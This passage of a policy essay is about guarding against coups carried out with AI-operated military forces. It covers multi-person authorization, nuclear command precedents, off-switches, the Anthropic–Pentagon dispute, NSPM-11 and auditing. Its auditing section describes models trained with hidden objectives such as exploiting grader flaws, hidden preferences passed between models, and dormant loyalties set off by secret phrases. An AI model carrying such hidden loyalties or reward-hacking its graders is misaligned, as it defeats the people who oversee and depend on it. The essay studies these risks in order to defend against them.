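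He says the Pentagon could write operating instructions that reflect the Constitution, the law and military policy, and load them into commercial models. A more ambitious option, in his view, is to work with developers on a code of conduct for military AI and train special models on it from the start. Written instructions would be quicker to produce and easier for Congress to read, but a general with access to the file could change them in minutes. Changing rules that a model had learned in training would take more time and more skilled people, any of whom could refuse to help.

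## Requiring several people to authorize the use of force

Engineers can build an AI-operated force so that moving a large part of it requires several people to agree, an approach known as distributed authorization. This can stop one person from misusing the force even if the machines can't recognize an illegal order. If a general signed a valid order to surround parliament, his robots would stay in their depot until somebody else signed it too.

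### Many small commands or one shared command

Forethought proposes two ways to require several people to authorize force. In one, junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, and a senior officer can use a large group only with their cooperation. Suppose a garrison divides its 500 patrol robots among 25 lieutenants, with 20 robots each. A general who wanted 200 robots to close off parliament would need ten lieutenants to agree. If each had a one-in-five chance of agreeing and decided independently, at least ten would agree about 2% of the time.

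In the other design, the 500 robots act as one coordinated group, but an order takes effect only after several people approve it. Forethought suggests that bigger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals. For example, one officer might be able to change a patrol route, while sending the whole garrison into the city might take several signatures. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

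Both designs make the general depend on other people again, but they fail differently. If the robots were divided among 25 lieutenants and only five joined him, he would have 100 robots, and the other 20 lieutenants would have 400 to stop him with. Armed units outside the plot usually decide a coup, and this design would restore them. Under the shared command, he would get no robots if he were one signature short, but with enough signatures he would get all 500, and nobody else in the garrison would have any.

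The lieutenants might not learn the purpose of their orders until the legislators arrived, while people who approve orders for the whole garrison could see beforehand what the plan would do. But with only a few approvers, a plotter could spend weeks trying to win over each one.

Assigning only a few robots to each officer would cancel much of the labor savings from automation. At 20 robots per officer, an army with 10,000 robots would need 500 officers on duty at any moment. Small commands would also be hard to reconcile with Petraeus and Flanagan's battalion-sized formations, which coordinate without human intervention, because 25 lieutenants would each have to agree.

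Dividing the robots into small commands would also work only if the general couldn't reassign them. If he could transfer them from a lieutenant who refused to one who obeyed, he would need only one obedient lieutenant. So an army that chose small commands would also need some version of the shared design, with several people approving any transfer.

### Nuclear crews

For decades, armed forces have required several people to act together when handling nuclear weapons. The American two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or with the controls that launch one. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile control center, two officers turn keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

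Coded locks called permissive action links add a second barrier by keeping a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. The United States fitted them to weapons stationed in remote places near possible battlefields, so that a thief or an officer acting without permission couldn't use them. The lock moves control from whoever holds the weapon to whoever holds the code, much as command software would with a robot.

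In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Peter Feaver (2017) calls the problem behind all such measures the "always/never dilemma". A country wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, because an enemy who thought otherwise might strike first. It also wants them never to work by accident or without that authority. A safeguard that helps with one aim can harm the other. If a country lets junior officers launch, an enemy can't disarm it by killing its leaders, but any one of those officers might launch by mistake.

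Feaver also warns about a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find ways around the restrictions, and the commanders may never learn about these workarounds. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. Officers in a robot garrison who needed three signatures for every order might likewise sign blank orders in advance.

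### The president's exception

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and that neither Congress nor military leaders can overrule him. The system is built for speed because a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this sole authority dates from 1948 and rests largely on policy tradition.

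In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The two officers in a control center check that an order is authentic, but they have no say in whether it is wise. Congressional Research Service analysts expect that commanders who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to discuss it with the president and get it changed than to refuse it. An army that copied this system would prevent a rogue technician from sending robots into the streets, but it would not prevent the person at the top from doing so.

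According to Robert Singh's *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (2018), China, India, Israel and Pakistan share the decision more widely, while Britain, France and North Korea concentrate authority much as the United States does. He recommends that an American president should need the agreement of others in the executive branch. He thinks involving Congress would be worse, because it could deadlock in a crisis and may lack the power to restrict a president's use of existing weapons.

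That constitutional argument also applies to robots. Robert Singh says that Congress clearly controls which weapons the armed forces buy, but that the power to direct military operations probably belongs to the president alone. A law requiring the president to get two more signatures before using robots might therefore fail in court. A law barring funds for any robot whose software accepts orders signed by only one person would be more likely to survive.

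Singh's article borrows Feaver's distinction between a crisis in which the military wakes up the president and one in which the president wakes up the military. There may be no time to consult anyone when enemy missiles are already flying, but there usually is when a president decides to use force on his own initiative. Most coup orders are of the second kind. A general who orders robots to surround parliament has chosen when to do it, so an army could require several approvals for such orders without slowing its response to an attack.

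### Splitting a key

A quorum is the number *k* of *n* designated approvers who must agree before an order takes effect. Command software can enforce a 3-of-5 quorum by storing five people's public keys and ignoring any order without valid signatures from three of them. It can also use a single key that no one person holds, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = x² + 2x + 7, and gives each of five people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three people can combine their points to reconstruct the parabola and find where it crosses the axis. Two people can't, because for every possible secret, some parabola passes through their two points and crosses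 the axis at that number. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures two points reveal nothing about the secret.

Once three people have combined their shares of a key, whoever runs the computer that combined them has the whole key and could later use it alone. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each approver's device produces a partial signature, and three partial signatures combine into a valid one without the whole key ever existing in one place. This protects only the key, however, and an engineer who can replace the robots' software can also reduce the number of required approvals from three to one.

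### When a quorum helps

If each of five approvers would independently sign an illegal order with probability *p*, the chance that at least three sign is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. The table compares this three-of-five rule with others. Its figures for lawful orders are based on the assumption that each approver signs 90% of the time, since people are sometimes asleep, out of reach or mistaken.

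| Rule | Illegal order, each signs with probability 0.2 | Illegal order, each signs with probability 0.6 | Lawful order, each signs with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 34% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 8% | 59% |

If the approvers are mostly honest, the 3-of-5 rule blocks more illegal orders than a single approver would. It also lets through more lawful ones, because an order can still be approved while two people are asleep. But if each approver would sign an illegal order 60% of the time, the rule lets through more illegal orders than a single approver would. A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the voters lean toward, so it helps only when *p*, the probability that an approver would sign an illegal order, is below one-half.

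Requiring all five signatures protects well even against a bad panel, but it would block 41% of lawful orders. No army would accept that failure rate in battle, but it might for orders to send robots to the legislature, because such orders should almost never be necessary.

The approvers' independence matters as much as their honesty. Suppose each approver has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order (*p* = 0.2). If all five always act together, a 3-of-5 rule passes 20% of illegal orders, the same share as a single approver. If they act together half the time and independently otherwise, it passes about 13%. Approvers might act together because they owe their careers to the same patron, or because they all read the same false report from one AI adviser.

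Approvers might also copy each other. One who sees that two others have signed may conclude that the coup will succeed, and officers usually want to be on the winning side. The software could reduce this by hiding the count until everyone had answered or a deadline had passed. Approvers could still phone each other, though calls could also help an honest panel discover that someone was lying to it.

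### Who appoints the approvers

A plotter who can choose some of the approvers doesn't need to persuade the rest. The table assumes that three of five approvers must sign, that his appointees always do, and that each of the others signs an illegal order with probability 0.2.

| Approvers the plotter appointed | Chance that an illegal order passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 100% |

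Adding more approvers does little to offset this, so who appoints them matters more than how many there are. Expanding an honest panel from five to nine, with five signatures required, would reduce the share of illegal orders approved from 5.8% to 2%. One loyal appointee on the panel of five raises that share by 12 percentage points. If the plotter picked people who would each sign with probability 0.6, enlarging the panel from five to nine would raise the chance of approval from 68% to 73%.

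The power to dismiss approvers is nearly as useful as the power to appoint them. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line fired the prosecutor. If each person asked had a one-in-five chance of agreeing to sign, a president who could replace anyone who refused would have to ask 15 people on average to get three signatures.

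An army could make this harder by drawing its approvers from separate institutions, giving them fixed terms, and delaying dismissals by several days. A vacant seat would have to count as a refusal. Otherwise a plotter could fire two approvers and claim the remaining three were the whole panel.

The same reasoning applies to proposals for nuclear orders, such as one Feaver mentions that would require additional cabinet officials to certify a launch in some circumstances. Because a president chooses cabinet members and can dismiss them, this would protect better against a hasty decision than against a president determined to break the law. It would still offer some protection, since a cabinet member can refuse, as Nixon's attorney general did.

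An approver who doesn't depend on the commander can make a great difference. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to an intelligence officer aboard, the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's flotilla, happened to be on board and talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing and whether he formally needed Arkhipov's consent. But Arkhipov held the same rank as the captain and didn't depend on him, which made it easier to object.

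### Evidence from divided armies

Governments have long used a cruder method, called counterbalancing, to keep one commander from controlling too much force. They keep several armed bodies, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police force, under separate commands so that none can seize power unopposed. Their experience is the best available evidence about what happens when a country splits its forces, though all of it comes from human soldiers.

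In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin combined data on state security forces in many countries over time with 16 case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where rulers counterbalance the army with other armed forces. Counterbalancing works mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because separate forces find it hard to coordinate. A presidential guard that expects the new rulers to disband it will fight, whereas a regular battalion may wait to see who wins.

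This finding counts against both of Forethought's designs. A quorum is a barrier to coordination, which De Bruin found to be the weaker mechanism, although a signature check is much harder to get around than a poor telephone link between two barracks. Dividing robots among 25 lieutenants isn't counterbalancing if the lieutenants serve in the same regiment and the same general decides their promotions. To use the stronger mechanism, a country would have to give some of the robots to a service whose officers would lose their jobs if the general seized power.

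Counterbalancing doesn't seem to make coup attempts rarer. According to a summary by Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, an early paper of hers found that it often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent. Regular officers resent a rival force that takes money and status from them, and some act before it becomes too strong. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), repeats that this resentment can provoke new attempts even as it becomes harder for them to succeed. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) was also unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents coups. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that dictators who fragment their forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, and that timing is essential.

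Splitting an army can also turn a failed coup into a war. De Bruin argues in her book that a force with a strong reason to resist may keep fighting when an undivided army would have ended the conflict in a day. Sudan is a recent example. Its ruler, Omar al-Bashir, built up a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 the two forces removed him together, and in April 2023 they began a civil war against each other. Jonathan Powell found in his doctoral dissertation that measures to prevent coups work, but that autocrats who relied heavily on them while facing a high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency.

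Robots might make both effects stronger. In the game with two colonels, a split costs each colonel 10 points because their soldiers would be killing each other. If only machines fought and the cost fell to 2 points, a colonel would defend the government as long as he put the chance that the other backed the coup below 56%, compared with 23% before, and he would never prefer to stay in barracks. More colonels would resist a coup, but colonels who disagreed would also be more willing to fight each other in the middle of a capital, using machines that don't tire. The 2-point cost is a low estimate, because a colonel who loses could still go to prison.

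### Speed, lost links and emergencies

Guns that shoot down incoming missiles have to fire before three people could approve the shot, so an army could exempt them from the rule. For other forces, it could require approval for each mission instead of each shot. For example, three approvers might authorize a formation to attack armored vehicles in a certain corridor for 24 hours, and its commander could then act alone within those limits. The authorization would have to name the place, so that an order approved for a foreign front didn't also cover the capital.

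*Losing the Loop*, a proposal by Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University, follows a similar principle. It would require human checkpoints when an operation reaches certain thresholds of escalation, and give machines more autonomy when time is short. It doesn't call for more than one person at a checkpoint, but an army could require a quorum at the highest thresholds.

Lost communications are a harder problem. An enemy that can kill the approvers or jam their links can paralyze a force that needs their permission. Suppose a surprise attack left each of five approvers with a 50% chance of being reachable. Enough approvers would be reachable half the time under a 3-of-5 rule and 81% of the time under a 2-of-5 rule. But if each approver had a 20% chance of signing an illegal order, the 2-of-5 rule would pass 26% of such orders, compared with 20% for a single approver.

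An army that requires several people to authorize force might let local commanders act alone when communications fail, but a plotter could then cut the link himself. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem. Giles David Arceneaux, writing for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that states endanger stability when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. A government could program robots at the front to continue their last approved mission when they lose contact, and a robot garrison in the capital to return to its depot. An enemy could exploit the second rule by jamming the garrison, but human guards could still defend the government.

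Every such system also needs an override for emergencies its designers didn't foresee, and a plotter will claim to be responding to one, as Yoon did in Seoul. If one person can declare the emergency that suspends the quorum, the quorum doesn't restrain that person. The override could require its own approvers, expire after a few hours, alert the legislature automatically, and exclude operations against the country's own institutions.

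Routine may weaken this safeguard more than emergencies do. An officer who approves 100 orders a day soon stops reading them. If habit led each of five approvers to sign 95% of illegal orders independently, a rule requiring three of the five signatures would let 99.9% of those orders through. This is another reason to require several approvals only for rare orders.

### Off-switches

Forethought argues that the remote off-switch for an AI-operated force should be hard-coded, because a model trained to stop on command might fail to do so in a situation unlike its training. For example, a simple circuit could cut power to the motors when it receives a signed code.

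Such a switch is an attractive target. An enemy who obtained the code could disarm the country, and a plotter could use it to shut down every robot except his own. A small force might then be enough to take the capital. Requiring several people to authorize the switch's use reduces this danger. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing or misusing his key and an 80% chance of using it to stop a real coup.

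| Rule for shutting down | Chance per year of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that it works in a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 94% |

On these invented numbers, a 2-of-5 rule is clearly better than letting any one person stop the force, because it makes a wrongful shutdown about 50 times less likely and is almost as reliable. The calculation again assumes independence, which would fail if all five people kept their keys in one office and a thief broke in. A country could also build separate switches for separate parts of its forces, so that one theft could not disarm them all.

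A remote off-switch works only if its signal reaches the robots. If they keep running when they lose contact, a plotter can jam the signal before he acts, but if they shut down, anyone with a jammer can stop them. This is Feaver's dilemma again. An army at war would have to choose robots that keep running, so a remote switch would protect a country best against machines stationed at home. Even there, a plotter whose engineers had the robots in their workshop for a week could probably remove the off-switch.

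### What armies require today

No armed force appears to require several people to approve an order to autonomous weapons. Ukrainian drone crews come closest in practice, since several people work on each strike. But that is because the drones take several people to operate, so the crews will shrink as software takes over their jobs.

Each of the two reviews in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in effect requires all three officials to approve acquiring a weapon, but neither covers the orders that commanders give it afterwards.

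The Senate's armed services committee wants to put much of that directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and record how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules would be useful protections against malfunctions, but the supervisors would normally be the commander's own subordinates, so a commander who meant to misuse the weapons could tell them not to intervene. The records would help investigators afterwards. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill hadn't passed and its future was uncertain.

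Governments are arguing about whether even one person must authorize the use of force. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", although it remained in the Pentagon's directive. In September, *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN and citing *The Washington Post*, reported that American and Russian diplomats had weakened a draft of international rules on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. They reportedly removed a requirement that a human check a target chosen by AI before a strike.

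## Suppliers, legislatures and courts as checks on commanders

A general can promote the officers who sign his orders and transfer those who don't. He has much less power over the company that writes his robots' software, the judge who hears a case about them or the legislators who fund them. They could keep him from acquiring machines that obey him alone, and they might discover his plans. In 2026 Anthropic tested a supplier's power by trying to stop the Pentagon from using its AI for two purposes.

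### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The relationship deteriorated that September, when the two sides negotiated over putting Claude on the Pentagon's chatbot site. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

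In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account and the petition's could both be true if he was describing the company's standard terms and the petition referred to its final offer.

Both refused uses would replace soldiers and intelligence analysts, who might disobey. Amodei had made that argument in public, but he also refused autonomous weapons for the simpler reason that today's models aren't reliable enough. He said he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

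On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon issued two notices under different procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

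### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March. Her order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic or prevent it from switching to another company. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond.

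The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after the Pentagon installed them, but Lin found that the company had no such access. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation. That proposal is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

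The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to the other notice and in April refused to suspend the designation. The judges were reluctant to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorized. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its reasons.

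Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. Until it does, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in department work, though other agencies may still buy it.

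The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect military AI that refuses unlawful orders. Katsas treated restrictions trained into a model as a possible security risk, even when the company is open about them. A supplier that trained its model to refuse an order against Congress might therefore be labeled a security risk, unless its contract required the refusal. A law requiring every supplier to train its models to refuse such orders would remove that possibility.

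### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected governments decide how a country fights, within the law, and that a company shouldn't add its own prohibitions. Voters didn't choose Amodei, and a different executive might refuse for worse reasons, such as a business interest in the enemy's market. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thinks Lin underrated the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

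The department also says it didn't intend the uses that Anthropic wanted to veto. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

Concern about coups partly supports the Pentagon's position. Forethought lists AI company executives among the most likely plotters, and an executive who could disable an army's software would have dangerous power. But Anthropic's two bans limited what the army could do with Claude and gave the company no way to command the army. The army can replace a supplier that declines one kind of work, just as it can replace an officer who resigns.

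The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects less than it seems to. Agencies can often buy Americans' location records legally, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on human judgment over weapons. The executive would mostly decide for itself what was lawful, with courts reviewing some of it months later. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations), say the dispute left open who should decide. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits. That would meet the Pentagon's main objection, since legislators are elected too. It would also bind a defense secretary as well as his suppliers.

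### What the other companies accepted

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, and that xAI has since supplied its Grok model. By May, eight companies had agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

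OpenAI's deal also had limits. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force, and that the department already followed both in law and policy. OpenAI's head of national security said the department could use the models only through OpenAI's cloud. She argued that nobody could therefore build them into an autonomous weapon, because such a weapon has to run its model on board.

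That limit makes sense for a drone under jamming, but it would do less to stop a coup. A garrison's robots operate near good networks, so cloud software could decide which robots close which streets while simpler onboard programs handled steering and firing. CSIS argues that software that assigns targets can make a force autonomous even if its drones are simple.

Other developers had loosened their terms before the dispute. OpenAI dropped an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Because so many companies were willing to sell, the Pentagon lost only one good model and had some months of disruption when Anthropic refused. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the designation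 cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic could afford that, and it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier might have given in.

### What the June memorandum says

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It says that trust in the American military rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders. It requires commanders, directors and agency heads to ensure that any use of AI respects the Constitution and privacy law.

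Agencies must also use contracts or other means to ensure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text doesn't mention limits on how AI is used, but the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets it as aimed at companies that want such limits in its advice to contractors, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

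The provisions affect a serving commander and a president differently.

| Provision | Effect on a commander's freedom | Effect on a president's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders answer for the lawful use of AI | Narrows it, if his superiors enforce the rule | Almost none |
| No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Narrows it, because he needs authority from above | Narrows it less, because he can authorize more |
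| No company can disable a system | Widens it, because a supplier can't cut him off | Widens it |
| Agencies drop companies that act against the policy | Widens it a little, by favoring suppliers who don't object | Widens it most, because he sets the policy |
| Agencies buy from several companies | Depends on whether he can switch between them | Depends on the same thing |

The ban on companies disabling systems would also stop a company executive from switching off an army to help a plotter, and it could still allow a remote off-switch controlled by public officials. But it puts all the power to stop the machines inside the government, and mostly inside the executive branch.

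A commander who spied on legislators without permission would clearly break the surveillance ban. But if the president approved the spying and his lawyers called it legal, the ban would add nothing to existing law. The memorandum also says that nobody can use it to sue the government.

Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the Biden-era memorandum and its replacement, and he has long supported holding human commanders accountable for AI. He adds that such accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does. Accountability through the chain of command is a good way to catch a captain who misuses a drone, but it does little when the person misusing the drones is at the top.

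### When several suppliers help

Through NSPM-11, the administration tells agencies to buy advanced models from several companies so that no single company can hold up the armed forces. Forethought recommends the same for military AI, but to keep any one company or plotter from controlling the armed forces.

Having several AI suppliers can make a coup harder or easier, depending on how the army uses them. Suppose the army has five suppliers, and each one's model has a 20% chance of carrying out an illegal order, independently of the others. If a general can send the order to any model he likes, the chance that at least one will obey is 67%, compared with 20% if there were only one supplier. If each model instead runs a fifth of the robots and he needs three-fifths of them, his chance of success is 5.8%. This protection requires that he cannot move robots from one supplier's software to another's,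 just as he must not be able to reassign them between lieutenants.

The same division helps against secret loyalties, but only if the uncompromised parts of the force would resist a coup. If each supplier had a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier would have a 5% chance of being wholly compromised. With five suppliers, the chance that most of the force was compromised would fall to about 0.1%, but the chance that some part of it was would rise to 23%. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army's machines could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

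The suppliers also have to be independent of one another, and having five companies doesn't guarantee this. Two of them might build on the same openly available model. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's hidden preferences by training on its output, even when the output looks unrelated to those preferences, provided that both started from the same base model.

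### Looking for secret loyalties

Forethought wants auditors to examine the models and the data and code that companies used to train them. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

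An army that buys access to a model through a company's cloud is in much the same position as the fourth team. To do better, its auditors would need material that companies guard closely, and a company that had planted a loyalty could give them doctored records. The hidden objective in the experiment also influenced the model's ordinary answers, so a loyalty that stayed dormant until somebody used a secret phrase would be harder to find.

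Audits can stop a careless plotter, or one at a company whose engineers keep honest records. But whoever the auditors work for can weaken them. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in the 1980s, and a defense secretary can't abolish it, but in May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) requires agencies to develop standard methods for testing military AI and send them to White House officials before publishing them. Auditors would be harder to silence if they also reported to the legislature.

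### Robots and the law on troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of "any part" of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force for domestic law enforcement. The person who illegally uses the force commits the crime, so a general who sent the Army's robots to make arrests would probably be as guilty as if he had sent soldiers. No court seems to have decided such a case.

Other rules fit robots less well. A related statute requires the Pentagon to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the armed forces in searches and arrests, but a robot isn't a member. The Pentagon may also lend equipment to civilian police, and courts have generally not counted such loans as use of the military. The law treats an autonomous patrol robot as equipment even though it does a soldier's work. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover federal police agencies, so a president could give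 them armed robots.

The Insurrection Act lets the president use the armed forces or "any other means" inside the United States, which easily covers machines, and no law requires Congress to agree first. Presidents used the act to enforce school desegregation, and in 1992 George H. W. Bush used it to send troops to the Los Angeles riots.

Judges limited domestic deployments in 2025. In June President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. On 2 September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by blocking traffic and controlling crowds, but an appeals court put his order on hold. In December the Supreme Court refused to let the president deploy the Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. The law he relied on lets him call up the Guard when he can't enforce federal law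 with "regular forces". The Court said this probably meant the regular military, and that the government hadn't shown any authority for the military to enforce the law in Illinois. The provisional decision didn't restrict his use of the Insurrection Act.

Breyer's ruling on the Posse Comitatus Act came 87 days after the president ordered the deployment, whereas Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. Courts can therefore stop a seizure of power through gradually expanding deployments, but they would almost always be too late to stop a coup. The law may help more in advance, by barring military robots from the capital. Their arrival there would then alarm other officers, who wouldn't have to guess whether it was a routine patrol.

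Some countries give the legislature a veto over the use of the military at home. Germany's constitution lets the government use soldiers against armed insurgents at home, but it must stop if either house of parliament demands it. South Korea's Assembly used a similar power against Yoon. In the United States, a group of legal experts convened by the American Law Institute proposed in 2024 that deployments under the Insurrection Act end after 30 days unless Congress renewed them.

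Robots could enforce a limit on domestic use themselves if their authorization to operate at home expired unless the legislature signed a renewal. A plotter who kept the legislature from meeting would then lose his robots. If the robots could instead operate until the legislature vetoed their use, he would gain by preventing it from meeting. Neither arrangement helps if he controls a majority, and most legislatures would want to give the government a day or two to respond to a real attack without their approval.

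### Whistleblowers and Congress

All of these outsiders need somebody inside to tell them what is happening. American law forbids the armed forces to punish soldiers for reporting wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general, and other laws protect contractors' employees. Stronger protection would make people more likely to talk, but it would help less if only a few people knew of the plot. In the example of the partly automated garrison, with 40 people aware of the plot, doubling each person's chance of raising the alarm from 5% to 10% would cut the chance that the plot stays secret from 13% to 1.5%. With three people, that chance would fall only from 86% to 73%.

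Presidents can weaken the offices that receive the reports. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them.

A newer order affects what Congress can learn from suppliers. Crowell & Moring reports that Trump told federal contractors on 20 November 2026 to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. These rules might help the president discover a general who was plotting alone, but a president who was himself plotting would learn that Congress was asking questions and could block some of the answers.

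### Bills in Congress and talks at the UN

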